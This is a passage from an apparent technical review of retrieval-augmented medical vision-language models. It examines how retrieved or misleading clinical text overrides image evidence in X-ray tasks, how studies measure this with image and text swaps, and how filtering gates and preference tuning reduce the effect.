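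Current sources can also disagree. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) put real questions from transplant patients to a system that drew on handbooks from several institutions, and found that the answer could depend on which handbook it retrieved. *ARCagent* (2026) treats detecting such conflicts as part of the search, using the conflicting guidelines on chronic fatigue syndrome. Both studies use only text. No one seems to have measured how often outdated or conflicting guidance worsens answers about images, and a test set with one gold answer per question would be poorly suited to measuring this. If two current guidelines disagree, the most useful answer may be one that gives both recommendations, with their dates and publishers.

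The tumour example shows the remaining kind of error, in which the model **applies a correct rule to the wrong finding**. Models make related mistakes in text-only studies, where the question already gives the patient's findings in words. In one child's case from the expert evaluation, the model first suspected parvovirus, so its query retrieved passages about parvovirus and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, an infection called ehrlichiosis. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that answered written exam questions using pictures of journal pages, and attributed about 30% of its errors on one exam to misinterpreting a relevant page.

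No study seems to have separately counted the medical image errors in which a model applies a good passage to a misread sign. Lingshu-32B classified 337 of the 496 errors (68%) as cases where the text and the image were both clear but the model failed to combine them or was misled. That category is broad enough that it could include good passages applied to misread signs. Lingshu-32B attributed only 26 errors to the limits of the model's vision, but it had the gold answer when it classified them, and a sign is much easier to call clear when the diagnosis is already known.

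Some indirect evidence suggests that medical knowledge isn't the weakest part of the models' reasoning. *OpenMedReason* (2026) scored the reasoning of five models before and after replacing each image with a blank one. Scores for medical knowledge fell by 19–26%, while scores for describing the image and for connecting facts to the case fell by 32–76%. Documents mostly add general facts, which the models could still recall without the image.

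A builder could count these errors by splitting the question in two. Without any documents, the model would first describe the relevant sign, such as whether the lump is bright or dark and on which kind of MRI image. It would then receive the passage and give a diagnosis. A radiologist would check the description against the image. A wrong description followed by a diagnosis that fits the passage would count as a correct rule applied to the wrong finding. The builder could also give the model the radiologist's description in place of its own and ask again. If the diagnosis becomes correct, the builder needs a model that reads images better, and adding more textbooks is unlikely to help.

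## Testing whether the image still counts

A model may take its diagnosis from the retrieved text even if it can correctly describe a sign in the image when asked. Developers can test which input an answer depends on by changing either the image or the text, keeping the other the same, and repeating the question.

### Swapping the text or the image

Suppose a model is asked whether an X-ray shows a pleural effusion. The X-ray does show one, and the text in the prompt describes one too. A text swap keeps the X-ray and replaces the text with a report of clear lungs. The correct answer is still "Yes" because the X-ray hasn't changed. An image swap keeps the text and replaces the X-ray with one of clear lungs, so the correct answer becomes "No".

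| | The model still answers "Yes" | The model now answers "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Text swap | The image outweighed the text, or the model answers "Yes" to everything | The text outweighed the image |
| Image swap | The image didn't decide the answer | The image affected the answer |

A model that still answers "Yes" after an image swap may not be relying on the retrieved text. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" to every question, so it would give the same result without that text. The builder therefore also needs to repeat the image swap with the retrieved text removed.

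Retrieval complicates this test because the image is also the search query. If the builder swaps the X-ray and lets the system search again, the reports change too, and the test no longer isolates the image's effect. The original reports therefore have to stay in the prompt, as they did when Xia and colleagues put noisy images into their MMed-RAG test.

In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on 10,000 chest X-rays and 2,000 eye images, each paired with its own clinical text. They then replaced either the text or the image with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. On the X-rays, swapping the text turned more than 60% of all answers from right to wrong for Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5. The models also tended to remain confident in their wrong answers.

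### GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro

In May 2026, Restrepo and colleagues repeated the test with eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 1,000 MIMIC-CXR cases, half normal and half with exactly one of five abnormalities, and asked the models whether each case was abnormal. The table gives accuracy for four of the models.

| | X-ray and own text | Text only | X-ray only | Contradictory text | Swapped X-ray |
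|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Restrepo and colleagues found that contradictory text lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro by about 0.65 each, while swapping the X-ray lowered them by 0.01. After the swap, they still scored answers against the original diagnosis, which matched the text but not the new image, so the small drop suggests that the models relied mostly on the text. When scored against the diagnosis for the X-ray it received, GPT-5 was right about 18% of the time.

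The last two columns measure almost the same thing. Both conditions pair an X-ray from one group with text from the other. One column shows how often the answer matched the X-ray, and the other shows how often it matched the text, so on a yes-or-no question they should add up to about 1, as they do for all four models. The image swap therefore confirms the text swap but adds little new evidence.

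The text-only column is more informative. A model that ignored the X-ray would be right 83% of the time with the correct text and 17% with contradictory text. With contradictory text, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 18% and 17%. The X-ray therefore had almost no effect when it conflicted with the text, even though both models got about two thirds of cases right from the X-ray alone. The image influenced MedGemma-4B a little more. It scored 28% with contradictory text, compared with the 19% expected from its text-only accuracy of 81%.

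The made-up earlier reports, up to five per prompt, did less harm. They lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.02 or less, and that of Janus-Pro, a small open model, by as much as 0.17. But the prompt still contained the patient's current text, so a model could have resisted the earlier reports by relying on that text, without using the X-ray at all. The earlier reports were also not entirely irrelevant, because GPT-5 had written them to describe normal results when the current X-ray was abnormal and vice versa, and one of the five was a contradictory chest X-ray report.

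### What a report does to the effect of the image

*ModaLens*, from September 2026, measured how much adding a report to the prompt reduces the effect of swapping the image. MedGemma-27B answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-ray cases from 293 patients. The researchers then replaced every X-ray with one from another study, nearly always of the same patient, and asked again. The swap changed 20.94% of the answers when the prompt had no report and 4.26% when it included the patient's report.

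According to the labels, the finding in question differed between the two X-rays on only about 21% of the questions, so a perfect reader would have changed only about that share of its answers. Without the report, the model changed its answers at close to that rate, but it often changed answers that should have stayed the same. On 800 questions where hand-checked labels differed between the two X-rays, its answer agreed with the new X-ray's label 51.9% of the time without the report and 37.8% with it. In an earlier run with a slightly different prompt and the report present, answers changed no more often when the finding differed (4.3%) than when it didn't (4.8%).

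The researchers varied the text to test whether the report's content matters or only the prompt's added length. This time, they asked one question per case.

| Text in the prompt | Answers that changed with the X-ray |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Neutral prose as long as the report | 8.2% |
| Standard clinical phrases | 7.1% |
| Report without the sentences about the finding | 11.6% |
| One sentence giving the answer | 3.1% |
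| Full report | 1.4% |

Neutral prose produces about a quarter of the full report's effect. A single sentence stating the answer produces most of it, and removing the relevant sentences eliminates it. When those sentences were rewritten to state the opposite, only 4.3% of the answers matched the original label.

The effect also appeared in two Qwen3.5 models and in LLaVA-NeXT, where the report lowered the rate of changed answers by 13 to 20 percentage points. But the effect varied greatly between findings. Without the report, MedGemma-27B answered "Yes" to nearly every question about atelectasis (partial lung collapse) and about support devices. Swapping the X-ray therefore changed even fewer answers than it did with the report, which shows that removing the report doesn't help when the model isn't using the image to answer.

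### Shifts too small to change the answer

An image can make a model less sure without changing its answer. *ModaLens* measures this with the margin

m = log p(yes) − log p(no)

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities of the two answers. Swapping the X-ray moved the margin by 0.69 on average with the report and by 2.31 without it. In terms of odds, a typical swap made "Yes" about two times more or less likely relative to "No" with the report, and about ten times without it. So the model didn't ignore the X-ray entirely when it had a report, but the X-ray rarely had enough influence to change the answer.

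For questions with several possible diagnoses, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MEDSYN*, propose a measure called evidence sensitivity. The builder removes one piece of evidence, such as a CT scan, and compares the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the sensitivity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

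S = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M)

with each sum running over the possible answers. It is 0 when removing the evidence changes nothing. With logarithms to base 2, its maximum is 1. If removing a scan moves a model from 90% and 10% on two diagnoses to 50% each, S is about 0.15.

The measure is most useful for comparing an image with an expert's written description of the same image. If a model read the image as well as the expert, removing either should have about the same effect. In the three models tested, the two effects were rarely close, and microscopy images usually had less influence than their descriptions. Poor image reading is a likely reason, since replacing all the images with experts' findings raised the accuracy of nine models by 11 to 19 points on 398 difficult published cases.

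Removing the patient's history and examination findings also raised accuracy, from 36.93% to 43.97% for Lingshu-7B and from 38.69% to 42.21% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained only two cases. The removed text was accurate and about the right patient, but the researchers suggest that it drew attention away from more informative images. Evidence sensitivity doesn't distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, because a misleading scan that changes the diagnosis scores as high as a helpful one.

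### When following the text is reasonable

Relying on the patient's report in these tests is defensible, because a radiologist wrote it after examining the image, and an expert's reading is better evidence than a weak model's. *ModaLens* acknowledges that deferring to an accurate report may be rational.

The accuracies of GPT-5 support this argument. Its answers were right 83% of the time from the text and 67% from the X-ray. If the two kinds of error are independent, then in an ordinary case where the two readings disagree, the probability that the text is right is

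(0.83 × 0.33) / (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67) = 0.71

Always following the text would then be GPT-5's best policy. That policy fails badly in the text swap because the researchers made the text wrong every time.

Another innocent explanation for high text-only accuracy is that the labels in both studies come from radiologists' reports, so a model given the report can read the text its label came from. Adding the X-ray to the report lowered MedGemma-27B's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) from 0.770 to 0.717, but this doesn't prove that the image misled the model. Its answers agreed less with the report-based labels, but nobody had independently checked the X-rays.

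None of this justifies following a retrieved report, because its author never examined this patient's image. In the test by Idoko and colleagues, only about 27% of the abnormalities in the retrieved reports were also in the patient's true report. Suppose a retrieved report mentions an effusion, but a model that reads X-rays with 67% accuracy finds none. If the starting probability is 27%, the chance that this patient has an effusion falls to about 15%, so the model should answer "No" despite its low accuracy.

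Neither Restrepo and colleagues nor the *ModaLens* researchers tested a retrieval system. Their prompts presented all the text as the patient's own, even when it came from someone else, so the results may not carry over to reports marked as another patient's.

A builder could run the *ModaLens* comparison with reference reports, which describe other patients, in place of the patient's own report. When the patient's own report makes answers less likely to change after an image swap, the model may be using good evidence sensibly. Reference reports are weak evidence about this patient, so they should make little difference to how often answers change after a swap. If 20% of answers change without them and 5% with them, the model is relying on them as if they described this patient.

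### Choosing the replacement image

The result of an image swap also depends on the new image, and a blank one makes the test too easy. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) tested nine models on 183 images that showed a lesion. When given a blank grey image, every model responded with a request for a better one. When the researchers erased only the lesion, the models still reported it in 42% to 57% of the images. Someone who tested only blank images would have concluded that these models depended fully on the picture.

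Agreement between the answers to a real and a random image can also mislead, because some of it occurs by chance. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) reports 61.9% agreement across 21 combinations of model and question set. The models answered "Yes" to 48.7% of the real images and 29.4% of the random ones, and two unrelated sets of answers with those rates would agree about half the time. The observed agreement was about 11 percentage points higher than that.

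A better replacement is an ordinary X-ray from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, taken from the same angle. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) goes further and searches for a similar-looking image with a different correct answer. The builder also needs to know how many answers change merely because the picture is different. Lotfinia and colleagues measured this by making two swaps for each question, without any report. One new X-ray had the opposite label for the finding and the other had the same label. They then calculated

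swap specificity premium = % changed by the opposite label − % changed by the same label

counting only answers that were correct at first. For Gemma-4-26B, the two percentages were about 54% and 22%, so its answers did depend on the finding. For Mistral-Small-4-119B they were 15.0% and 13.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Its answers changed, but not because the disease was present or absent.

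Gemma-4-26B left nearly half of its originally correct answers unchanged when the new X-ray had the opposite label. Because the model had no report, the unchanged answers must come from weak image reading or from assumptions based on the question.

### A finding the model never reports

Averages over many findings can hide a finding that a model never detects. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested whether models could detect pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall can make the lung collapse. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected none of 432 cases. On the same X-rays, MedGemma-4B detected 38% and Lingshu-7B 67%.

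Poor labels don't explain this result. The same two models again detected none of 432 pneumothoraces, including the 144 largest, in a second collection where radiologists had outlined each one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also missed every case under four different prompts, and a version ten times larger found only 19 of the 432 in the original set. In their explanations, the models wrongly described the lungs as fully expanded. On a balanced set of X-rays, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 97.6% confident on average but got exactly half right.

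Some information about pneumothorax reached the language model in both systems but never produced a "Yes". Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations. On the outlined X-rays, it ranked a positive case above a negative one 72% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 75% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kale and Bajwa didn't add any reports, but their result matters for retrieval. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B starts answering "Yes" after receiving reports that mention a pneumothorax, the answer depends on the text, because the image alone never produced it. Recall would rise from zero with retrieval, making the system look much better, but the model might also answer "Yes" for a healthy patient whose retrieved reports mention a pneumothorax. A builder should therefore check recall from the image alone for each finding, and should not rely on retrieval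 to compensate where that recall is near zero.

### Tests of newer models

Lee and colleagues ran a similar text swap in 2026 with newer models, using preliminary notes on the current X-ray. One version of each note matched the X-ray and the other pointed to a particular wrong finding. The table gives the percentage of the 240 cases that each model labelled correctly.

| | X-ray alone | With matching note | With misleading note |
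|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4 | 70.8 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2 | 66.2 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3 | 68.8 | 10.4 |

Across the ten models, misleading notes overturned an average of 78.1% of the answers that were correct from the X-ray alone, and 85.3% of the resulting errors matched the finding in the note. An earlier X-ray from the wrong patient overturned 35.7%, but only 18.0% of those errors matched the finding it was meant to suggest. Text was therefore much more likely to lead models to the specific wrong diagnosis it suggested, although the misleading X-rays may also have been harder to interpret. These models already read X-rays poorly, so the argument that it is reasonable to follow good text applies to them too.

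Telling a model to rely on the image has mostly failed. In tests by Restrepo and colleagues, telling models to put the image first made no meaningful difference, and in *ModaLens*, warning that the report might be wrong had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues had more success with GPT-5.5. On 73 cases it had first got right, misleading notes led it to get 76.7% wrong with the usual prompt and 75.3% wrong when told to treat the image as the main evidence. Telling it to prefer the image whenever the two disagreed reduced this to 41.1%. They didn't repeat the test with matching notes, so it's unclear whether GPT-5.5 became better at resolving conflicts or just relied less on all notes.

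*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) found a related problem in current products. It tested seven, including Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, on 32 difficult real cases. One of the recurring failures the expert graders listed was trusting a misleading history over correct imaging. Only one case was designed to test that conflict, though, so the study can't show how common the failure is.

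The newest models tested in a controlled way are Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but the misleading input in that test was a second image rather than text. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 chest X-rays with computer-generated photographs of external signs. Some photographs matched the disease suggested by the X-ray, and others showed a harmless or unrelated lookalike, such as ordinary acne in place of chickenpox.

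| False findings in the lookalike photographs | Photograph alone | With the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0% | 45.0% |

The invented findings tended to fit the X-ray. GPT-6 Astra correctly described a birthmark when it had only the photograph, but called it a bruise when the X-ray suggested an injury. The increase for Gemini 4 Argon could be due to chance, because the test used only 40 photographs. X-rays that fitted the photographs reduced errors in all three models. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test of these models using another patient's report.

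## Reducing the harm by filtering evidence and training the model

If other patients' reports lead a model to write false findings, developers can keep the misleading reports out of the model's input or train it to be less influenced by them. A gate is a rule for selecting which retrieved items reach the model, and the simplest gate limits how many are passed on.

### Choosing how many reports to pass

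A single report may lack the information a question needs, while twenty will usually include some that have nothing to do with the patient. In *RULE*, Xia and colleagues choose the number of reports, k, with a statistical test. The builder sets a limit α on the error rate, a list of candidate values of k, and a tolerance δ, which is the acceptable chance of approving a value that breaks the limit. The test then goes as follows:

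1. For each k, the model answers n questions with known answers, using the k closest reports. FR(k) is the share it gets wrong.
2. Two formulas each give an upper bound on the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were α or higher.
3. The smaller bound is the p-value for that k.
4. The builder accepts k if its p-value is no more than δ divided by the number of candidates.

The two bounds are

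p₁ = exp( −n · h(min(FR, α), α) ), with h(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

p₂ = e · P( Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈n · FR⌉ )

The function h measures the distance between the observed error rate and the limit, and is 0 when they are equal. Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n answers if each has probability α of being wrong, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The factor e, about 2.72, keeps the second bound valid for answers that earn partial credit, but isn't strictly necessary for yes-or-no answers.

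Suppose a builder has 500 questions, a limit of 0.20, five candidate values of k and a tolerance of 0.10. Each value then needs a p-value of 0.10/5 = 0.02 or less.

| Observed error | Errors in 500 | p₁ | p₂ | Smaller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70 | 0.0022 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | Accepted |
| 0.17 | 85 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 | Rejected |

Both observed rates are under the limit, but a model with a true error rate of 20% could too easily make only 85 errors by chance. With these settings, a value of k passes only if it gives 78 errors or fewer.

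Each value that breaks the limit has at most a 2% chance of passing, so the chance that any such value among the five passes is at most 10%. In other words, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted k has a true error rate of at most α. The builder can therefore pick any accepted value, such as the one with the fewest observed errors.

This guarantee covers only the average error rate on questions like those in the test, not the risk of error for an individual patient. For example, the 70 errors might be 20 among 400 questions about healthy people and 50 among 100 questions about people with small effusions. The system would pass with an error rate of 14%, even though it was wrong on half the questions about small effusions. The guarantee also stops applying if the hospital's scanner, mix of patients or library changes.

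The proof also assumes that the questions are independent. Xia and colleagues' test sets have between four and six questions per image, and answers about the same image can be wrong together. If the 500 questions in the example came from 100 patients, and each patient's five answers were either all right or all wrong, the effective sample size would be 100. An error rate of 0.14 would then have a p-value of 0.22 and fail the test.

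The test also counts all errors together, so it can accept a k that makes the model perform worse than it does without retrieval. A builder can guard against this by including k = 0 among the candidates.

Xia and colleagues tested the effect on LLaVA-Med-1.5 in 2024. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| | IU-Xray (chest) | FairVLMed (eye) | MIMIC-CXR (chest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.47 | 63.03 | 75.79 |
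| Basic retrieval | 77.15 | 66.21 | 67.35 |
| Retrieval with k chosen by the test | 78.62 | 80.61 | 76.54 |
| Preference tuning and basic retrieval | 84.07 | 84.81 | 80.14 |
| Preference tuning and chosen k | 87.84 | 87.12 | 83.92 |

On MIMIC-CXR, basic retrieval lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Choosing k recovered that loss, but accuracy ended up less than a point higher than with no reports. If the over-reliance ratio of 58.69% comes from the same run, basic retrieval changed about 19 of every 100 answers from right to wrong and about 11 from wrong to right.

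### Cutting the list where similarity drops

RULE uses the same k for every patient in a collection, even though one X-ray may have ten good matches in the library and another only one. Xia and colleagues addressed this in *MMed-RAG* by looking for a sharp drop in the similarity scores. The system ranks the reports and calculates

uᵢ = log( Sᵢ / Sᵢ₊₁ )

where Sᵢ is the score of the report in position i. At the first position where uᵢ exceeds a fixed threshold γ, the system keeps the reports up to that point and discards the rest. If five reports score 0.62, 0.60, 0.59, 0.41 and 0.40, the values of u are 0.03, 0.02, 0.36 and 0.02. With γ = 0.2, the model receives the first three reports.

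This cut-off modestly raised LLaVA-Med-1.5's question-answering score, an average of accuracy, F1 and AUROC, from 77.12 to 79.56 on IU-Xray and from 72.69 to 75.74 on the eye images. The method removes reports that are much less similar than those ranked above them, but if the top three all describe the wrong disease, the model still receives them.

The threshold also depends on the search program. In the chest X-ray test by Idoko and colleagues, the best matches for different patients all scored between 0.860 and 0.979. Even a drop from the top of that range to the bottom gives a u of only 0.13, so a threshold of 0.2 would never remove anything. The quarter of studies with the highest similarity also had the highest rate of retrieval-induced hallucination, so stricter similarity rules would not have made that system safe.

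### Matching on disease

Idoko and colleagues simulated a gate that compares diseases and lets a report through only if its findings overlap enough with the patient's, as measured by the Jaccard index. With a minimum index of 0.2, a report passes if it shares one finding out of three, and the model could still copy a finding that the patient lacks.

| Gate | Reports kept | Unsupported findings | True findings covered | Normal patients protected |
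|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 0.60 | 4 of 28 |
| Most similar report only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 13 of 28 |
| J ≥ 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 28 of 28 |
| J ≥ 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 28 of 28 |
| No finding the patient lacks | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 28 of 28 |

The first three numbers in each row are averages over 100 studies. A normal patient counts as protected if no abnormal report gets through.

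The gate at J ≥ 0.2 cut unsupported findings from 2.18 to 0.84 per study, and the remaining reports still covered 60% of the patient's true findings, whereas keeping only the most similar report nearly halved coverage. The useful and harmful reports were therefore largely different reports, and a gate could in principle separate them.

However, this gate used the true labels from each patient's own report, which nobody has when a new X-ray arrives. Its protection of all 28 normal patients was also true by definition, because any abnormal report scores 0 for a normal patient. The unchanged coverage is better evidence, because the gate could have removed true findings along with false ones. Idoko and colleagues only counted findings in the reports that passed. They didn't have LLaVA-1.5 write new reports from them, so the effect on its output is unknown.

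The researchers also tried replacing the true labels with labels taken from a report that LLaVA-1.5 wrote from the X-ray alone. LLaVA-1.5 misses most findings, so few reports matched, and coverage fell to 0.16. They recommend using a dedicated chest X-ray classifier instead, but such a gate would repeat the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier missed a small effusion, the gate would block reports that mention one and pass reports of clear lungs, giving the answering model extra support for the wrong answer. If a classifier is accurate enough to choose the reports, a builder should check whether its labels alone would help the model just as much.

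Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Making Medical Vision-Language Models Think Causally Across Modalities*, built something close to this gate without using true labels. A vision-language model extracts links between image features, findings and diagnoses from paired images and reports, and people remove the implausible links. For a new image I, each retrieved report R then gets the score

score(R) = (1 − α) log p(diagnosis, findings | image) + α sim(I, R)

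where α is now a weight between 0 and 1. A report scores well if its findings are likely given the features of the new image, and not only because the embeddings are close.

Yang and colleagues' version of LLaVA-Med-1.5, which was also preference-tuned, reached 84.91% accuracy on MIMIC-CXR questions with ten reports. Accuracy fell to 82.15% without the filter that removes low-scoring reports, but only to 84.10% with five reports and 84.60% with twenty. This suggests that choosing the right reports matters more than choosing how many to use. The method still depends on the system reading the image features correctly, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many correct answers the remaining reports made wrong.

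### Retrieving by region or phrase

Even a report about the right disease can contain unrelated findings, so retrieving smaller pieces of text should leave less to copy by mistake. *AR-RRG* describes a system that does this for chest X-rays:

1. A detector draws boxes around possible lesions and names each one.
2. The system retrieves one whole report whose findings match the detected ones, as a guide to structure.
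3. For each box, it retrieves three phrases that radiologists wrote about similar-looking lesions.
4. It looks up the ten most similar X-rays and adds any finding present in more than 60% of them, which means at least seven.
5. A language model writes the report from the image, the retrieved text and the list of findings.

The experiments added these parts one at a time. The F1 for CheXbert's 14 labels was 0.543 with the detector alone and 0.548 with the whole report added. Adding the phrases improved the wording but lowered F1 to 0.526. The accuracy of each phrase is limited by the accuracy of its box, and the detector's average precision, scored out of 100, was 69.1 for enlarged hearts but 2.2 for lung opacities (hazy or white areas).

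Step 4 raised F1 to 0.582, but it adds findings by taking a vote among other patients. Across 3,403 test images, it added 1,087 true findings and 625 false ones. About 69% of the added pleural effusions were correct, compared with a third of the lung lesions and a quarter of the consolidations (areas where fluid or other material fills the lung). For rare findings, the vote mostly attributed other patients' diseases to the current patient. A builder could limit this step to the findings for which it is usually right, or use it only to suggest where a radiologist should look again.

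The complete system reached an F1 of 0.630, after the researchers gave the language model direct input from the image and trained it to write reports. They didn't test it with mismatched retrieval. Retrieving by region seems a sensible way to remove irrelevant findings, but these results don't show that it makes copying less likely.

### Teaching the search program which reports help

The search programs so far learn to match images with text, but their training doesn't account for whether that text led to a right answer. Mazor and Hope (2025), in *Lightweight Joint Optimization of General-Purpose Vision-Language Models and Retrievers*, used the answering model's results to train the search program.

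They first trained the answering model to use retrieved images and text. Then they froze it and had it answer each training question several times, with a different retrieved item each time. Suppose three items give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing by their sum gives target shares of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The search program has its own shares, based on its similarity scores, and training reduces the difference

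KL = Σₖ pₖ log( pₖ / rₖ )

where pₖ is the target share of item k and rₖ is the search program's share. If the search program starts with shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the difference is 0.31. It falls to 0 only when the search program's shares equal the target shares. In use, the model again answers once per item, and the system averages the answers, giving more weight to the items the search program prefers.

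This method needs little training data; the smallest training set had 546 images. Each run used one GPU. Compared with training only the answering model, the method raised the average F1 on five image classification tasks from 0.42 to 0.47 for Qwen2-VL and from 0.47 to 0.50 for Pixtral. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose by about two points for both models.

The method rewards a retrieved item for leading to the right answer, whether or not it is good evidence. In one example, the question was whether a breast ultrasound showed cancer, and the gold answer was "No". The original search returned a caption about an "ill-defined low echoic lesion", and the model answered "Yes". After training, the search returned a caption about another patient's shrinking lymph nodes, and the model answered "No", although the caption doesn't support that answer.

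Mazor and Hope also found many images for which different retrieved items led to different answers. These images were harder for every model they tested, including models without retrieval. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, and a developer can run the model once with each retrieved report and send the case to a radiologist if the answers conflict.

If an oracle that knew the correct answer picked the best retrieved item each time, Pixtral's accuracy on yes-or-no questions would rise from 85% to 92%. The paper's 2026 version, *LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models*, treats this gap as a sign that useful items get lost among less helpful ones. Using OpenAI's o3 model to pick the best item didn't close the gap. Some of it may be impossible to close, because a model that guessed at random on a yes-or-no question with each of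 five items would be right at least once 97% of the time, and the oracle would count that as a success.

### Building the training pairs

No filter will block every misleading report, so the model also needs some ability to answer correctly when one gets through. RULE, MMed-RAG and HeteroRAG all train this ability with preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the better one. The three methods differ in which mistakes the pairs correct, and the question about pleural effusion can illustrate each kind.

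One kind of preference pair trains the model to ignore misleading retrieved text. For example, an X-ray shows clear lungs, so the correct answer is "No". The model answers "No" from the image alone but "Yes" when it also receives reports of effusions, so the pair favours "No" over "Yes". RULE uses only this kind of pair. It runs every training question with and without retrieval and keeps those where retrieval made a correct answer wrong. This gave 1,579 pairs from 6,761 questions for IU-Xray, 2,259 from 6,271 for the eye images, and 1,106 from 4,951 for MIMIC-CXR. Basic retrieval therefore spoiled between 22% and 36% of all answers, depending on the dataset.

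MMed-RAG includes one kind of preference pair to help the model understand retrieved text and reason with it. For example, suppose the model is asked whether an X-ray shows an effusion, and the X-ray shows a small one. The model misses it and answers "No" from the image alone, but answers "Yes" after receiving reports that mention an effusion. The pair marks "Yes" as the preferred answer over "No".

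Training can discourage the model from answering from the text when the image is wrong. Suppose an X-ray shows an effusion, and the model correctly answers "Yes" when given suitable reports. The builder then replaces the X-ray with an unrelated image but keeps the reports. If the model still answers "Yes" with the reports but not without them, its answer came from the text. The training pair then favours "Yes" with the right image over "Yes" with the wrong one.

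Chen and colleagues use all three kinds in HeteroRAG. They build the first two kinds three times, by removing the reports, the documents or both, so that the model learns when to use each source. Their loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β log [M(A₊ | x₊) / M₀(A₊ | x₊)] − β log [M(A₋ | x₋) / M₀(A₋ | x₋)] )

A₊ is the favoured answer and x₊ is its input, while A₋ and x₋ are the disfavoured answer and its input. M is the model in training, M₀ is a frozen copy, and σ and β work as they do in training the query generator. The first two kinds of pair have the same input but different answers, and the third has the same answer but different inputs. If both were the same, the two terms would cancel and the model would learn nothing.

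The model can learn how to treat retrieved text only if the training input includes it. Chen and colleagues' algorithm explicitly includes the text. The published algorithm for MMed-RAG stores only the image and the question for the first two kinds of pair, although the paper's theoretical section includes the text. This detail is worth checking when rebuilding the system.

The choice of wrong image also matters. MMed-RAG takes the least similar image and adds heavy noise, while HeteroRAG takes the least similar image of the same type without adding noise. For a chest X-ray, that could be a scan of another part of the body. The model can pass such a test by detecting that the picture is noisy or doesn't fit the question, without checking for fluid at the bottom of the lungs. Using a similar chest X-ray without an effusion, with "No" as the favoured answer, would make the test harder and closer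 to the real task. None of the three systems trains on such pairs.

Xia and colleagues also give a proof about the third kind of pair. They define the weight of the image v as

weight = E[ ( ∂ log M(A | x) / ∂v )² ]

which measures how strongly the answer's probability responds to small changes in the image. If the original model gives the image little weight, then under their assumptions the training increases it. This doesn't prove that the added weight falls on the part of the image that shows the disease.

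Of the first two kinds of pair, one teaches the model to reject a report and the other teaches it to accept one. The model can learn to do both properly only if it can tell which report fits the image. If it can't see a small effusion, it can learn at most how often reports in the training library are right. It may then trust a less accurate library just as much.

### What the training changed

On the eye images, MMed-RAG's training reduced LLaVA-Med-1.5's over-reliance rate from 43.31% to 8.38%. If this rate is a share of the final errors, as seems likely, the number of correct answers that retrieval made wrong fell from about 16 in every 100 answers to about one. If it is a share of the answers that were correct without retrieval, and training did not change the model's accuracy without retrieval, the number fell from about 27 to about 5.

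The copy-reference rate, measured by replacing the original image with a noisy, unrelated one, fell from 55.08% to 28.19%. So in more than a quarter of these cases, the trained model still gave the right answer for the original image without having received it. GPT-4o, without this training, had a lower copy-reference rate (12.54%) but a higher over-reliance rate (24.80%). A model can therefore be good at detecting a wrong image and still follow a wrong report.

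With RULE, the error rate fell by 42.9% on average and the over-reliance ratio by 47.3%. That ratio is a share of the errors, so the number of answers that retrieval turned from right to wrong fell by roughly 70%. Training also reduced the model's attention to the retrieved text, but Xia and colleagues show this for only one randomly chosen case.

It is less clear how much of the higher accuracy comes from handling retrieved text better. The training questions came from the same collections as the test questions, and GPT-4 wrote both sets in the same yes-or-no style. The model could have improved by learning what these questions and their answers are usually like.

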